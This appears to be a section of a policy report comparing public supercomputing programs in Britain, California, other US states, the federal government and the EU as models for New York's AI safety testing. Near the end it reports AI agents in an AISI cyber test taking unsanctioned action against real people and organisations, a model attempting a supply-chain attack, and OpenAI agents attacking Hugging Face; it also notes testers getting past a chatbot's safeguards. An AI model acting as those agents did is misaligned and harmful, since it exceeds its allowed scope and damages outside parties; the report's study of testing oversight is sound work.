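Whether the attorney general suspected a broken framework or a false statement, she or he would next get the company's test records from before the release. If they showed a failure rate of 3 percent when the company published 1 percent, the attorney general would have a strong case. If they showed 0.6 percent from a reasonable test, the good-faith exception would probably protect the company, though it might not if the company kept repeating the old number after learning of the Center's result.

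## Comparing other public computing programs

In 2023, Britain promised its new AI safety institute priority on a publicly funded supercomputer, a plan much like New York's. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has become one of the world's leading testers of frontier models, mainly because of its staff, money and agreements with developers rather than the supercomputer. No other American state seems to have tried the same thing. California comes closest, with a proposal to test models on a public computer that the state hasn't funded.

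### Britain's supercomputer

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 GPUs, each about as fast as one of Alpha's original H100s, which makes it roughly six times as powerful as Empire AI's two machines together. The national government pays for it. In *Isambard-AI*, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) put the cost at more than £200 million for the hardware and more than £300 million over five to six years of service, including power and support staff. They list AI safety among the machine's priority research areas.

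In November 2023, the UK government promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, priority access for work on risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. The next day, the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised the institute priority access too. The term "priority access" did not specify how many GPU-hours the institute would get or whether its jobs could interrupt other people's.

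The institute began testing models before the full machine was available. A small first phase opened to early users in 2024, but regular users didn't get access to the whole system until August 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Those models were closed, so most of the computing presumably ran on the developers' servers.

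AISI doesn't appear to have published the size of its share of the machine, and its list of publications doesn't show which evaluations used the machine. The best evidence of what the institute got is in the acknowledgments of two research papers.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI removed text about biological threats from a model's training data, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the model on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this tampering for much longer than models whose developers had added safeguards after training. The team filtered the data on donated commercial GPUs but ran the tampering experiments on "the Isambard compute cluster", probably Isambard-AI, though older Bristol machines have the same name. The models had 6.9 billion weights, so by the arithmetic used earlier for fine-tuning,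 a 300-million-token tampering run would take about three and a half GPU-hours on Beta.

Geodesic Research, an outside safety group funded by donations, got time on Isambard-AI through AISI for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). Its researchers say this access made the work possible, but they also needed API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training text and grade the results.

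Both teams trained models whose weights they held, and neither checked a company's published safety claim.

Researchers without AISI's help have to apply through open calls, which are poorly suited to testing. *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call from the UK's national research funding agency, UKRI, requires projects to request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours. The example test takes 2,800 GPU-hours on Beta. On Isambard-AI's older GPUs, it would take about 7,000 if only peak speed mattered, or 39,000 if Beta's full advantage in inference applied, both below the minimum. The call's priority areas include materials, nuclear fusion and medical research but not AI safety.

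Isambard-AI also limits each job to 24 hours. Wright, Day and colleagues encountered this limit when they tried to run long-lived software on it (*Placing the Control Plane*, 2026). Testers who wanted to watch a group of agents for three days would have to stop and restart the experiment at least twice.

Other users also compete for time on Isambard-AI. Start-ups in the government's £500 million Sovereign AI program get dedicated access, and a group of British firms is using the machine to build a national open-weight model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). New York should expect similar competition if Empire AI succeeds as an economic development project.

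### What AISI had besides a supercomputer

AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million in government money, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, far less than the leading companies pay, but enough to attract people who want to spend a few years in public service. In the spring of 2026, its testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They needed experience and software that could send thousands of prompts, but hardly any GPUs of their own.

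The institute's relations with developers mattered as much. By the end of 2025, AISI had a research partnership with Google DeepMind and was working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under those companies' wider agreements with the government. In April 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, which would have been very hard without a standing team.

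Britain has committed more to its testing institute, AISI, than to Isambard-AI. New York has more than $500 million for Empire AI and $30 million in gifts to operate the Center. The comparison is rough because the sums cover different periods and AISI also buys computing and gives grants. But correcting for this would have to change the figures a great deal before New York's balance between people and machines looked like Britain's.

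AISI has priority on a national supercomputer, but it turned to a commercial cloud for some of the research it funds. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, it offered up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services credits. Credits let researchers start without waiting in a queue for academic computing.

AISI's weakness is that it depends on cooperation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that ministers created the institute without legislation, and that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access before a release. The institute's researchers also don't get information about how the leading models were trained. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI, which showed how quickly its access could shrink.

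### California's CalCompute

California's plan for a public AI computer, called CalCompute, has survived a veto and a change of law but still has no state money. It began in SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have created a consortium to design the computer. The bill would also have required developers of the most capable models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling it too stringent and restrictive, according to *California takes another crack at regulating AI*.

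Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly says lawmakers addressed opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They kept CalCompute, which the analysis describes as a cluster "to support AI research and safety testing".

In the CalCompute law, the California Legislature asked for a design that would foster research "that benefits the public" and give more people access to computing. The law doesn't mention testing. CalCompute would be a fully state-owned cloud platform with its own expert staff, within the University of California if possible. A consortium of 14 unpaid members, including academics, labor representatives, public interest advocates and technical experts, had to report by January 1, 2027, on costs, funding, governance and how to choose users. But the section takes effect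 only when the legislature appropriates money for it.

California left CalCompute out of its budget in a May 2026 review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). An independent group then formed its own consortium with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency. It includes researchers from seven California universities, and Empire AI also takes part. *CalCompute framework report research funding*, on the crowdfunding site Manifund, is an appeal for donations to write the report.

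The volunteers expect to finish their report by January 1, the date the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* still lists for the official one. Their report will be useful if it shows who already has spare computing capacity, but it won't commit the state to build anything. UC CalCompute Coalition's *What the Consortium Does* acknowledges that the official consortium can't exist without an appropriation. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the University of California and the state's community colleges are meanwhile discussing more AI computing of their own.

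### Paying for tests with developers' fees

CalCompute became much more closely linked to safety testing on November 16, 2026, when the Government Operations Agency recommended that the state build it and let independent researchers use it to test advanced models, evaluate safeguards and look for security risks. The agency proposed funding it with a surcharge on the fees that developers will pay to independent verification organizations.

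The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September, requires the state to certify private AI testers by January 2028. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), also from September, sets a deadline of May 1, 2027 for the application rules. Private testers could therefore start work well before a public machine is running.

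The November recommendations would also make the verifiers' work compulsory. A summary from the governor's office, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release. Without that requirement, perhaps few companies would pay verifiers, and the surcharge would raise little.

Suppose developers paid verifiers $50 million a year and the surcharge were 10 percent. The surcharge would raise $5 million a year, far too little to run a machine like Isambard-AI, which costs more than £50 million a year over its lifetime. That $5 million would pay for about 220 example tests of an open-weight model at the rental price of $8 per GPU-hour given earlier, or for ten tests of a leading closed model at $500,000 each in API fees.

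A recent investigation suggests that the money would be better spent on API fees. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, used about $400,000 in API credits to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR's work may have been excellent, but investigators shouldn't need to ask the company they are investigating for computing. A public testing fund would solve that problem without requiring California to buy GPUs.

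Daniel Romo, who directs the volunteer consortium, supports the testing proposal but told StateScoop that it was "such a small aspect" of the larger effort. Romo wants universities, nonprofits and local communities to have some control over the technology. A computer with that many purposes would face the same competition for time as Empire AI, so California would need to set the testers' share in the law or the budget.

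*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems for its law to work. California has done more than New York to decide who may serve as evaluators and how to pay them, but New York currently has better hardware.

### Massachusetts, New Jersey and Florida

In December 2024, Massachusetts announced an AI Hub and an expansion of a computing center in Holyoke that several of the state's research universities run together. The state and its partners expected to invest more than $100 million over five years. The shared ownership resembles Empire AI's, though the Holyoke center had operated for more than a decade before the AI expansion began.

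New Jersey's AI Hub opened near Princeton in 2025. Its founding partners are the state's economic development authority, Princeton University, Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave, which together committed more than $72 million. Independent tests would be awkward to run there because Microsoft develops AI models and CoreWeave rents computing to AI developers.

The University of Florida shares its HiPerGator supercomputer with the state's other public universities. Gifts from Nvidia and one of its founders paid for much of the machine's first AI expansion in 2020, and a 2025 upgrade added about 500 B200 GPUs, the same model that Beta uses. Florida's machine is therefore at least as strong as New York's for testing open-weight models.

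All three states set up these programs for research, education and economic development. None appears to have given a regulator or safety tester a right to computing time.

### Federal computing and federal testers

The federal government separates its shared academic computing from its testing of frontier AI systems. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in 2024, gives American researchers access to computers, data, models and software from agencies and companies. In September 2026, the foundation launched a permanent operations center for the resource, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

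A Binghamton professor could apply to this program for an AI safety study, and the pilot's first call for projects prioritized safe and trustworthy AI. But the program selects research proposals competitively, so it would be no faster than Empire AI for a test DIGIT needed within a week.

CAISI, which tests models for the federal government, will receive about $10 million this year, according to The New York Times. If the New York Center's $30 million gift lasts five years, it will provide $6 million a year, or about 60 percent of that amount. But CAISI can also draw on developers' unreleased models and on other agencies' weapons experts and secure computers.

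OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues for federal testing on similar grounds, citing the government's classified intelligence and its expertise in biological and nuclear defense. OpenAI would also find it convenient to deal with one tester instead of several states, but the argument is sound for questions about the most dangerous weapons.

The voluntary federal reviews of unreleased models create three problems for a state tester. First, the developer's staff will be busy with federal reviewers in the weeks when early access would be most useful to New York. Second, the state has no right to the federal results, some of which will be classified. Third, developers that depend on good relations with the White House might hesitate to give an early version to a state that is fighting the White House over AI law.

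New York can still use CAISI's published work. The Center could rerun on Beta some of CAISI's tests of open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and compare scores. Matching scores would give it good reason to trust its own setup before testing a model that CAISI hadn't covered. If CAISI were willing, the two could also share test software and warn each other of mistakes, without exchanging confidential information about companies.

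A new administration or a budget cut could change CAISI's priorities, however, so New York shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Europe's power to demand a model

The European Union can legally require companies to let it test their models, whereas New York has to ask. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Since August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, on companies that refuse.

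The European Commission's AI Office handles this work. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 the EU appointed 60 independent experts who can warn the office about dangerous models. The Commission also invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million in technical help with AI safety evaluations.

The EU's AI Factories give start-ups, small companies and researchers time on supercomputers paid for by the EU and its member countries. They exist mainly to help Europeans build AI. Europe's public supercomputers have little to do with testing AI systems, and nothing in the AI Act makes the EU AI Office's testing depend on them.

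The enforcement power is only a few months old, so it provides no evidence yet about how well compelled testing works. But it shows that a legislature can create such a power without first building a supercomputer. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would move toward a similar power, though federal preemption could block it.

### Could several states share one facility?

California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws for frontier developers, according to *Trust but Verify*. The same few companies will send documents to all three states, and their models behave the same way in each, so paying for the same tests three times would be wasteful.

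Suppose five developers each release two important models a year, and testing each model costs $500,000 in API fees. Three states would spend a total of $15 million a year if they tested the models separately, but $5 million if they tested them together. They would also save on labor, since 1,000 good tasks cost about $600,000 to write no matter how many states use the results.

States already do something like this with taxes. The Multistate Tax Commission audits large companies on behalf of its member states, so a company doesn't have to go through the same audit in each one. In 1978, the Supreme Court upheld the agreement that created the commission, even though Congress had never approved it. The court reasoned that the commission exercised no powers that the states lacked, and that each state could leave. A joint testing body that only reported its findings to state officials would seem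 to fit that reasoning. A simple contract between universities would raise even fewer legal questions.

Confidential documents would be harder to share because New York's protection for developers' reports might not apply in another state. *CA SB53* exempts developers' reports to California's Office of Emergency Services from public records requests, but a California judge could decide that the exemption doesn't cover a copy sent from New York. The states would also have to agree on whose request would come first after an incident, and each attorney general would need a witness who could explain the test in that state's courts.

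A shared facility would also make one bad decision more damaging, because if the only testing team used a weak method, three states would get the same wrong results. AISI and CAISI reduce that risk by working both jointly and separately. The states could do the same if two universities ran the most important tests independently on their own machines.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, proposes a national version in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It objects that companies still produce the safety evaluations themselves or choose the outside firms that do. Its clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators. A few states could start a small clearinghouse without waiting for Congress, and its fund could assign an evaluator to each model so that developers don't choose their own.

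The states should therefore begin by sharing tasks, software, API costs and results, and decide later whether to share a supercomputer. A test that runs on Beta can run on rented GPUs in California, so a shared machine would add little. New York could propose this arrangement through the volunteer CalCompute consortium, since Empire AI is part of it.

### The programs side by side

The table covers computing programs only, so it leaves out testing bodies such as CAISI.

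| Program | Who pays | Who may use it | Testers' right to time | Known safety work | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI, New York | State, members and donors | Researchers at member institutions | None announced | No test results from the Center | Two machines running, a third due in 2028 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | National government | Researchers, public bodies and companies | Priority promised to AISI, amount unknown | Training and tampering experiments on models | Running |
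| CalCompute, California | Nobody yet | Undecided | Proposed for independent researchers | None | Volunteers' report due January 1 |
| Holyoke center, Massachusetts | State and partners | Mainly university researchers | None known | No state testing program known | Five-year AI expansion under way |
| AI Hub, New Jersey | State, Princeton, Microsoft and CoreWeave | Researchers and start-ups | None known | No state testing program known | Open since 2025 |
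| HiPerGator, Florida | University, Nvidia and a donor | Florida's public universities | None known | No state testing program known | Running |
| National AI Research Resource | Federal agencies and companies | American researchers and teachers | None known | Academic research | Operations center launched in September |
| AI Factories, EU | EU and member countries | Start-ups, companies and researchers | None known | No link to enforcement known | Some running, others being built |

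### What New York could copy

The best-supported idea is a permanent testing staff funded separately from the computer. AISI says a special structure within the government lets it operate like a start-up, and it has recruited more than 100 technical staff. New York couldn't match that number with $30 million, but it could copy the flexible hiring and pay. Binghamton may find this easier than DIGIT would, since a university can use donations to raise salaries.

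AISI's practice of passing computing time on to outside researchers is also worth copying. If Empire AI reserved a small share for the Center, the directors could, with Empire AI's permission, offer some of it to a skilled nonprofit that has no supercomputer. The evidence is modest, consisting of two good research projects, but the practice would take little computing time.

AISI has tried the kind of secure enclave that the Center might want for unreleased models. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and AISI supplied confidential biology questions. The nonprofit OpenMined set up the enclave, and the evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in place. The trial shows that the method can work for a fixed set of questions when the developer cooperates, but not that it would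 work for a week-long test of an agent.

The Center can start with AISI's software instead of writing its own. AISI has released Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, along with dozens of ready-made tests and a guide to the engineering behind them. Its optstop tool ends the parts of a test whose results are already precise and uses the remaining runs where uncertainty is greatest. That could reduce API fees and the Center's use of Beta.

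New York should also learn from AISI's worst accident. By late September 2026, the institute had disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). It has since changed its security and says that more work remains. A network of professors could also lose control of a test, since an experienced national institute did. The Center should run agents in cyber tests on separate computers with no open connection to the internet, and never on Beta alongside 300 other projects.

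New York could improve on Britain's arrangement by publishing refusals. In its annual report, DIGIT could list which developers the Center asked for access, what each one provided and how long it took. No program compared here has shown that publishing refusals changes companies' behavior. But it needs no new law or computing time, and legislators would learn whether voluntary access was working before they decided whether to require it.
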